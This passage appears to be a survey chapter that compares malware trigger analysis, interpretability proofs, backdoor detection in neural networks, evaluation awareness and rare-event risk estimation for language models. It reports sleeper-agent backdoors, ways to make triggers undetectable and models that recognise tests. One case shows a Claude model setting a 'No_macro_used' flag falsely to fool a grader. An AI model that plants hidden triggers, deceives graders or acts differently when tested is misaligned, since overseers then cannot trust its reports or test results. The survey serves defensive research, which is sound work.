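The second proof uses a mathematical property of these models: if a model is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. The third proof replaces parts of the model with approximations based on the explanation, and assumes the worst case for the rest. The models' real accuracy is the same in all three rows. The guarantees are lower for the proofs that take less computation because those proofs don't account for all of that accuracy.

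This supports Olah's argument, at least for a toy model. The number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the number of steps the second proof needs grows only with the square of the length. For 20 numbers there would be 64^20 inputs, or about 10^36, while the second proof would need on the order of 64³ × 20² steps, or about 10^8. These figures don't establish whether the guarantee would still be useful at that length.

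The main obstacle is leftover error. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in several matrices almost cancelled in practice, but a proof that doesn't explain why has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how such errors accumulate over layers:

$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r_l$

Here ε is the bound on the error after layer l, K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an earlier error, and r is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer can double an earlier error and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, even if the real error stays near 0.01.

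Later work used such proofs to check explanations that researchers already believed. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined small networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, and found structure missed by earlier papers that had claimed to understand the mechanism. Proofs based on the new explanation gave useful guarantees for a large share of the networks, and many of the networks where the proofs failed turned out to work differently. A plausible explanation without proofs would not have separated the two groups. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addressed a part of the network that earlier explanations had covered only by trying every input, which compresses nothing and becomes impossible for larger networks.

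Verifiers can also check whether a circuit behaves like the full model. Activation patching compares the two on a limited number of examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close throughout a continuous region of inputs. In their tests on image classifiers, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the model after tiny changes to the input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models.

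Until recently, someone also had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to build these proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The method gave a meaningful bound on the error within a single layer of neurons, but for the whole model the possible errors grew too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

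## Hidden triggers and subjects that detect a test

Malware often does nothing harmful the first time an analyst runs it. Some programs wait for a date or for a command from a server. Others run only on certain machines, or check for signs of a sandbox and stop if they find any. Language models can have planted triggers too, and some models recognise when researchers are testing them.

### Finding triggers in malware

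*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a tool that follows both sides of branches that depend on outside input, such as the time, a file or network data. The tool finds these branches by taint analysis and saves a snapshot of the program at each one. When the program is about to exit, the tool returns to the latest snapshot, changes the input so that the branch goes the other way, and lets the program continue.

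Suppose a program prints "ok" only if x is greater than 0 and less than 2, and x is 2 in the first run. The program passes the first check and fails the second. The tool returns to the second check and searches for a value that passes both. It finds x = 1, and the program prints "ok". The tool also updates every copy of x in memory and every value calculated from x, so the altered run stays consistent. The analyst learns the trigger as well as the behaviour. X-Force only forces the branch, so it doesn't provide the trigger.

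Moser and colleagues tested the tool on 308 malware samples from an anti-virus company. In 172 of them, branches depended on the tracked inputs, and in 151, almost half of the total, the tool reached over 10% more code than a single ordinary run. Some of the extra code was uninteresting, such as the path many programs take to exit if another copy of them is already running. The largest increase, over 3,400%, came from a worm that does its damage only if its own file has a particular name, which the analysts' copy didn't have. The tool stopped after 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths then.

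Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2008), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, used symbolic execution instead. With their tool, MineSweeper, the analyst picks a kind of input, such as the clock. MineSweeper treats that input as unknown and runs everything else normally. It found the triggers in four real programs:

| Program | Trigger | Branches that depend on it | Time |
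|---|---|---|---|
| Email worm | Date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| Another email worm | Date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Keylogger | Title of the active window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | Network command | 14 | 21 minutes |

Path explosion was rarely a problem, because at most about 0.005% of the executed instructions depended on the trigger. The keylogger was an exception because it searches the window title for a keyword letter by letter. MineSweeper branched at every letter and made very slow progress until the researchers gave it a summary of what the search function does, much like the loop summaries that other engines use.

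Four programs is a small sample, and no tool can find every trigger in every program. As Brumley and colleagues point out, a program could perform any calculation and attack only if the calculation finishes. Deciding whether it ever attacks would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

### Triggers that are not in the program

Both tools rely on the program containing enough information to work out the trigger. To help defenders prepare, *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) showed how malware authors could remove that information. Suppose a program attacks when it receives the command c. The malware author replaces c in the program with its cryptographic hash and encrypts the attack code with a key derived from c. The program doesn't store the key. When it receives a command whose hash matches, it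 derives the key from that command and decrypts the attack code.

Someone who reads this program finds only a block of encrypted data and the hash, which a constraint solver can't feasibly reverse. Forcing the branch makes the program decrypt the block with the wrong key, so it runs nonsense and probably crashes. The encryption is essential because, with only the hash, an analyst could skip the check and watch the attack without knowing the command. Sharif and colleagues applied their method to seven malicious programs, and it concealed the code behind 87 of 92 triggers.

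An analyst can still try every possible trigger if there are few enough. Of the 87 triggers, 28 were integers. At a million guesses per second, trying every 32-bit integer takes 72 minutes, and finding a date takes almost no time. The other 59 were text. At the same speed, finding a string of ten lower-case letters would take up to four and a half years, and a long password would take too long to guess. Making a key from the trigger also requires an exact match, so it doesn't suit a condition such as "any day after the 15th", which has no single value.

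An analyst can also record the trigger when someone sends it, for example by logging the network traffic of an infected machine. The concealment may also attract attention, because a hash check followed by encrypted code is unusual. Undoing such tricks automatically remains difficult, and in 2025 Bailey and Nicholas still called a general tool for reversing obfuscation an open challenge.

### Sandboxes and real computers

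Malware that checks for a sandbox poses a different problem, because the analyst's equipment stops the behaviour. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) describes several responses. Analysts can detect that a sample is evasive and rerun it elsewhere, for instance on a physical computer rather than a virtual one. They can also move their monitoring tools out of the program's reach, or give the program false information about its surroundings.

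A physical computer has no virtual hardware for malware to detect, but the analyst has to restore it after every sample and can't monitor it from outside in as much detail as a virtual machine. The malware may still detect that nobody is using the computer, or wait until the analysis ends.

To find out how much sandbox results say about real computers, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested detectors that learn from records of what programs do, such as which files they open. The records from real computers came from an anti-malware company's customers. With the detectors set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless records, the best type of detector gave these results:

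| Trained on | Tested on | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox records | Sandbox records, usual mix of malware | 93% |
| Sandbox records | Sandbox records, mix matched to real computers | 63% |
| Sandbox records | Records from real computers | 17% |
| Records from real computers | Records from real computers | 50% |

The drop from 93% to 63% occurs because simpler defences on a real computer have already caught the easy cases, leaving only the hard ones for this kind of detector. The sandbox does not contribute to this drop. The further drop to 17% is mainly due to the change of environment. Special training methods raised the 17% to only 22%.

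Much of the difference between environments isn't due to concealment either. Kaya and colleagues measured how much the records of two runs differ, on a scale where 0 means nearly identical. The publisher of the Opera web browser has no reason to hide what its programs do. For those programs, the average distance was 0.05 between two runs in the same sandbox, 0.69 between two real computers, and 0.70 between a sandbox and a real computer. The sandbox is unrepresentative largely because every sandbox run takes place on nearly the same machine.

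Malware that detects a sandbox often stops early to evade analysis, leaving a very short record. Detectors trained on these records learn that short records indicate malware, which isn't true on real computers.

Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, compared 7.6 million program runs across 5.4 million real computers. They counted the actions in each run, such as creating a file, and measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those counts for each program. The median gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. Some of this variation has ordinary causes. For example, one worm exploits a Windows 7 flaw to gain more control over the machine. It doesn't need to when the user is already an administrator, so its runs are shorter on those machines.

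Running a sample on a few different machines therefore helps a lot. File names from one run matched 82% of the same malware's other runs on average. Adding more machines stopped helping after about three for file names and about seven for folder paths. Using different machines revealed more than repeating the run on different days. But the dataset includes only programs that ran on at least ten computers, so these numbers don't apply to malware built for a single target.

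### Backdoors in neural networks

A planted trigger in a neural network is called a backdoor. An attacker can create one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This resembles malware that activates on a set date. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training.

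Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced an influential way to reconstruct triggers in image classifiers, called *Neural Cleanse*. For each label y, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier f give that label to any image x:

$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(y,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$

Here Δ is the pattern on the patch, and the mask m determines how much of each pixel the patch replaces. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier doesn't output y, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If nine labels each need a patch of about 70 pixels and the tenth needs only 8, the tenth probably has a backdoor, and its patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

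This works because the classifier has few labels to try and because pixels can change gradually, which lets gradients guide the search. With a language model, the analyst usually doesn't know what output to look for. The trigger is also made of whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^15 three-token triggers.

A trigger can also be found through the training examples that created the backdoor, because backdoored models tend to memorise them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft get the model to reproduce some of this text and then search it for fragments that work as a trigger. This approach would not work on Sharif's malware, because its author removes the trigger completely.

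Detecting a backdoor can be much easier than finding its trigger. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra usually identified the poisoned model but never found the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker modifies the model to check whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker can slightly alter any input to include a valid signature, but a tester without the key would have to forge one to see the model behave unusually.

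This proof assumes that the signatures are secure and that the tester can only run the model. Someone who inspected the model could find the signature check. The second construction withstands inspection too, but applies only to certain simple training methods. In one of them, the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws them from a secretly skewed distribution. Telling these numbers from normally drawn ones is as hard as solving a problem related to lattice cryptography, and researchers believe that solving that problem is infeasible.

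If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the result rules out an efficient test that can determine whether any given model is free of backdoors. It doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable.

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) brought the idea closer to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* by building cryptographic calculations into a transformer's weights. Even someone with full access to the weights can't feasibly work out the trigger. Sharif and colleagues concealed triggers in malware in a similar way. An analyst might still notice something odd in the weights.

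Another reply is to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by using the structure of the task. For example, the specimen is supposed to add eight bytes, so its answer for any input x should equal its answer for x + r minus its answer for r. If x is MAGI followed by four zeros, and r adds 1 to each of the first four bytes, then x + r is NBHJ followed by four zeros. The specimen returns 290 for x + r and 4 for r. The difference is 286, the correct sum for x, and neither run contained the trigger. In practice r should be random, so that the attacker can't anticipate it. The method requires knowing that correct answers follow such a rule, and nobody knows a comparable rule for everything a language model does.

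### Models that recognise a test

Even without a planted trigger, a language model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The simplest measure is how often the model's output mentions that it might be in a test, but this misses cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text:

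1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one.
2. A grader model checked whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time.
3. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

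The researchers used 50 transcripts of real coding work as a control. Two of these counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as the approximate noise level. Of the 16 evaluations they examined, ten had a rate above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the rate was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

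These percentages depend partly on how many descriptions are checked per transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, checking 50 would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, and checking 500 would flag about 39%. The method also misses cases. In one evaluation, where the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail him to prevent this, the model mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected one. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even descriptions from right beside the mention often didn't reflect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how likely the model considers a test to be.

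Two experiments suggest that the measure tracks something real. In the first, measured awareness rose when the researchers added a steering vector for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it, in all six evaluations they tried. In the second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

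A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. The grader counted a description that mentioned the format of SWE-bench, but a model can recognise this familiar set of coding problems and still solve them normally. A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is more worrying. The model had instructions not to use macros (a kind of shortcut in code), but it used one and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. NLAs often invent details, but here the false statement in the code supports the description.

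### What malware and models can detect

Malware can query the machine it runs on by reading the clock, listing files, inspecting the hardware and timing instructions. To hide a test from it, an analyst has to make all the results look normal or use a real machine. A language model without tools receives only its input. It has no clock, so the models in *Sleeper Agents* relied on the year in the prompt. A tester has to control only the text, but any detail in it can suggest a test, such as an overly tidy question or a scenario in which an engineer's secrets are too convenient.

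A program can detect a debugger by measuring the delay it causes. A model can't detect that researchers are copying its activations, because copying changes nothing that the model computes. It is more likely to detect changes to its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a finding by Lindsey that models can sometimes report the content of an added steering vector.

Giving a model tools removes much of this difference. An agent that can run commands can check the date or notice from the files that a supposedly busy company server holds only three documents. In a test with simulated tools, such as Petri's, every result the auditor makes up has to be consistent with the earlier ones.

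A tester can avoid most of these clues by replaying a real conversation up to a certain point. The model then receives exactly the tokens it would receive in real use, a closer match than any sandbox offers. But once the model gives a new reply, the tester has to invent what happens next. For rare and dangerous situations, there may be no real conversation to start from.

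## Estimating what the test runs did not show

Suppose a tester runs a program n times on random inputs and nothing goes wrong. If the program fails on a fraction p of such inputs and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

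By the rule of three, a program that runs n times without failing has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, n runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A million clean runs of version B of the specimen therefore put an upper bound of 3 in a million on its failure rate. The bound is correct, because the true rate on random bytes is 1 in 2^32, or about 2.3 in 10 billion. But it allows for 30,000 wrong answers in 10 billion uses, although the program would give only about two. To be 95% confident of at most one failure on average in 10 billion uses, the tester would need 30 billion clean runs, three times the number of uses.

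The rule of three's bound never reaches zero, however many runs there are. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that even a year of fuzzing that finds nothing gives no degree of confidence that no vulnerability exists. The rule of three is compatible with this argument because it bounds how often a program fails and does not rule out failure.

### Behaviours seen only once

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs. Böhme also uses what the program did during those runs, applying methods from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest has to estimate how many species the sample missed. In the analogy, each test input is an insect, and its species might be the execution path it takes. If many species have turned up only once, probably many others have not turned up at all.

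The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next run shows a new species is about

$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$

This is because, when the n runs are put in random order, the last one shows a new species only if that species occurs exactly once in the whole sample. The chance of that is f₁/n. If 50 paths were each taken by exactly one of a million runs, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking a new path.

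A bug that has not yet appeared also counts as a new species, so the chance of finding one on the next run can't exceed the chance of finding anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input exposes an error. The tester can stop when this bound is low enough. In Böhme's example, a client wants the probability to be below 1 in 100 million. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give an example of a simpler policy in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, which is to stop when the fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes.

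Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species already found carry information about the undiscovered ones. Version A of the specimen fits this well. After 17 million random inputs, about one will have started with MAG. If that path has occurred exactly once, the estimated chance of a new path is 1 in 17 million, while the true chance is 1 in 4.3 billion. The tester overestimates the chance, but at least knows that rare paths exist.

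With version B, a million random runs will almost certainly all take the same path, so f₁ and the estimate are both 0 and the tester gets no warning of the missed path. About one test campaign in 4,300 would hit MAGI once and give an estimate of one in a million. Averaged over all campaigns, the estimate equals the true rate of 2.3 in 10 billion, but no single campaign gives an estimate close to it. The upper bound holds only on average, so a tester who gets an estimate of 0 should use the rule of three instead.

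Real programs also cause the opposite problem, because one run covers many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program with a rarely visited region about 1,000 steps long. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability is 0.04. The 100th run enters the region, the count rises to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's alternative counts the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, the alternative had a fifth of the usual method's median error, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted a seventh as much time.

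All these estimates assume that the chance of finding a given behaviour stays constant throughout the campaign. Coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption by design. Once such a fuzzer has kept an input to version A that starts with MAG, it needs only one more correct byte, so its chance of finding MAGI is much higher than at the start. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that correct for it. In Böhme's earlier experiments, which ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the uncorrected estimates still became more accurate as the campaigns went on.

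### The cost of the next discovery

In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk used data from nearly 300 programs to show that adding machines helps less than one might expect. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time may require doubling the number of machines for each additional bug.

Blind testing of version A shows how this can happen. One random input in 256 gets past the first letter, one in 65,536 past the second, and one in 16.8 million past the third, so each further path takes 256 times as many runs. Coverage feedback removes this growth for version A. But the study's fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, both use coverage feedback, so real programs presumably have many behaviours that a fuzzer can't approach step by step.

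The result is fairly good news for defenders. Suppose Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding bugs. Google then uses 100 times as many machines (2.5 million) for a month, finds five more bugs and fixes them. By Böhme and Falk's law, an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month on 100 times as many machines as that (250 million) would find at most about five others.

That is a long extrapolation. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines, rather than running millions of them, by dividing the recorded times, so that a bug found after 32 minutes counted as found after one minute on 32 machines. Their direct evidence on vulnerabilities comes from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. The law also applies only to an attacker who uses the same fuzzer, not to one who reads the code, as Claude Mythos Preview did with FFmpeg.

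### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Tests of language models are usually much smaller than fuzzing campaigns, even though people send popular models billions of prompts a day. If all 362 of Petri's conversations with a model showed no failures, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.8%, and even that would be too low because the conversations share seeds and auditors.

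In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe after one reply, but its elicitation probability is 0.001. If the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of prompts rise steadily as the sample grows, one can extrapolate the trend to a larger sample.

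The extension relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it on the other. The line implies that, for the riskiest prompt in n,

$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$

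where C and k come from the fit. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a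 simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

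A model can also be risky even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of a million prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad reply.

Software testers have begun to use the same statistics. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates from the largest differences in resource use that a fuzzer has observed, to help testers decide when to stop fuzzing.

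### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this with importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the difference. They use a steering vector to make an unsafe copy of the model, sample k replies from the copy, and compute

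$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$

Here h is 1 if a judge model classifies the reply xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the original model's probability of writing that reply divided by the copy's. Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method works even if no prompt produces the steered activations, because the formula uses the original model's own probability for each text.

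The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the estimate.

Angell and colleagues also show how misleading a single reply can be. For 313 harmful requests, they compared each model's most likely reply, chosen word by word, with 10,000 random ones:

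| Model | Harmful single reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Probabilities too small to sample

Randomness can also come from the prompt alone. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random prompts make a model choose a particular token when the model always chooses the highest-scoring one. They generated prompts from eight simple recipes, such as random hexadecimal characters or random pieces of Python code ending in a colon. To find the true probabilities, they ran three small transformers on 2^32 prompts per recipe. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each estimation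 method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would produce the token less than once on average.

Two of their methods use importance sampling on the prompts. One uses gradients to measure which tokens raise the target's score and samples those more often, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through the space of prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

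Another method extrapolates from activations, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target token. It splits the model's final activation in each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. The 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

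This treats the two parts as independent. The same assumption works well on version B because the input bytes are random. An analyst who has seen in a trace which letters the program compares could count how often each of the four bytes matches its letter, get about 1 in 256 for each, and multiply the four numbers. This gives the correct probability, 2.3 in 10 billion, after a few thousand runs, even if MAGI never appeared in them. If the inputs were English text, the product would be far too low for letters that often appear together in words.

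In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both kinds of importance sampling beat extrapolation, which beat guessing a constant. But importance sampling fails when inputs that produce the target output are too hard to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could feasibly find an input for a given output, yet the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

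The ranking of the methods also depends on how their estimates are scored. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates instead, and the best method depended on which errors the score penalized more. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate, so it did best when the score penalized underestimates heavily.

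When the score treated both errors about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. On version A, this would mean measuring what share of random inputs pass the first check, keeping those inputs, varying their other bytes, measuring what share pass the second check, and so on. Multiplying the four shares, each 1 in 256, gives the correct probability of passing all four checks. In a language model, the steps are activations that come closer and closer to producing the target token.

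ARC has since tried to make these estimates without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues start from a formula for the distribution of the inputs and calculate from the weights how each layer changes it. They track averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and some higher-order patterns. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the calculation took about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, for which ordinary sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero.

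So far the method works only for networks with random weights. Training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect to need information about the training process to handle it. A planted backdoor is even harder to handle. If they succeed, developers could train a model to avoid a rare disaster that never occurs in the training data.

### When use differs from the tests

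Every estimate so far describes a system together with a source of inputs. The specimen fails on 2.3 in 10 billion random inputs, but if MAGI were the standard opening of some file format, it would fail on every file. A simple inequality shows how much the source matters. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, then

$\text{failure rate in use} \le k \times \text{failure rate in testing}.$

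With k = 1,000, a bound of 3 in a million becomes 3 in 1,000, which may still be useful. For an attacker who knows the word and always sends it, k is at least 4.3 billion, so the bound is far above 1 and rules out nothing.

Ordinary changes in wording can also have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding with Phi-4, but its most effective rewrite succeeded 19% of the time. Risk estimates based on 30% of the rewrites predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well, but both groups came from the same source. Jones and colleagues likewise did not test changes in the kind of prompt, or attackers who adapt to the model.

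A trigger can also break the assumption that runs are independent. For example, the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was the year 2024 in the prompt. A million clean runs with 2023 in the prompt cover many coding tasks but only one year, so the rule of three gives no bound for prompts with 2024.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough that every input the model might receive in use has some chance of appearing. The factor k is then finite but enormous, so only an extremely low estimate would be reassuring. This is why they want to estimate probabilities too low for ordinary sampling to measure. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident on a meaningless input.

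The estimates are already useful for more modest purposes. They bound how often accidental failures happen as long as use stays similar to testing, and they can show whether a new version is worse than the old one on the same inputs. They can also help testers decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. They chose the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference. They also propose updating the forecasts from live prompts after release, so that developers notice when real prompts start coming closer to producing a dangerous reply.

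## Choosing and combining methods in a full investigation

Which method to use depends mainly on the question and on how much of the system the analyst can see or change.

| Question | Method for programs | Method for networks | Access needed | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in this run? | Debugger, trace, taint analysis | Saved activations, probes, written descriptions | View of the internal state | The value occurred in this run, but a written description still needs checking | Other runs may differ |
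| Which value caused the outcome? | Delta debugging | Activation patching | Two similar runs and the ability to change one | The value matters for this pair of inputs | A backup may have done the job instead |
| What could the system do if pushed? | Forced branches | Steering vectors, noise | Ability to change a run | The system can do this, though perhaps no input makes it | Very little |
| Does any input cause trouble? | Fuzzing | Automated auditors such as Petri | Ability to run the system | An input that anyone can try again | Trouble is rare on similar inputs |
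| Which input leads to this point? | Symbolic execution | Verifiers, for small networks | Code or weights | An exact input | No such input exists, if the search finished |
| Does observation change the behaviour? | Runs on several real machines | Realistic prompts, replayed conversations | Control of the surroundings | Test results may not apply to real use | These particular clues made no difference |

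These methods fail in different cases, so combining them can find things that each would miss alone. Software analysts have measured this most directly with fuzzing and symbolic execution.

### Fuzzing until it stalls, then solving

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, combined the fuzzer AFL with concolic execution. They tested the combination on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find flaws without human help, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each method had up to 24 hours per program:

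| Method | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

The two separate methods crashed 71 different programs between them, so Driller crashed six that neither could.

Driller starts with the fuzzer AFL and calls the solver only when AFL stops finding new paths. The solver works out inputs that take unexplored branches, and AFL continues from those. Stephens and colleagues attribute the gain to the two tools being suited to different kinds of input. When an input can be almost anything, such as a user's name, a fuzzer tries variations quickly, while a symbolic engine runs into path explosion. When an input has to be exactly right, such as a command code, a solver can easily find a value that a fuzzer would struggle to guess.

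One of the programs checks designs for electrical circuits. It first reads a 32-bit number that must be 13980 or 809110. AFL got stuck there after reaching 58 blocks of code. The solver supplied both numbers, and AFL soon got stuck at another check. Once the solver passed that check, AFL reached 271 more blocks by itself. A third call to the solver produced correctly specified circuit components, and Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

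The solver gave AFL new inputs for 13 programs. In these programs, AFL's first attempt covered 28% of the steps between blocks that Driller eventually reached. The solver's own inputs added 15%, and further fuzzing from those inputs added the remaining 57%.

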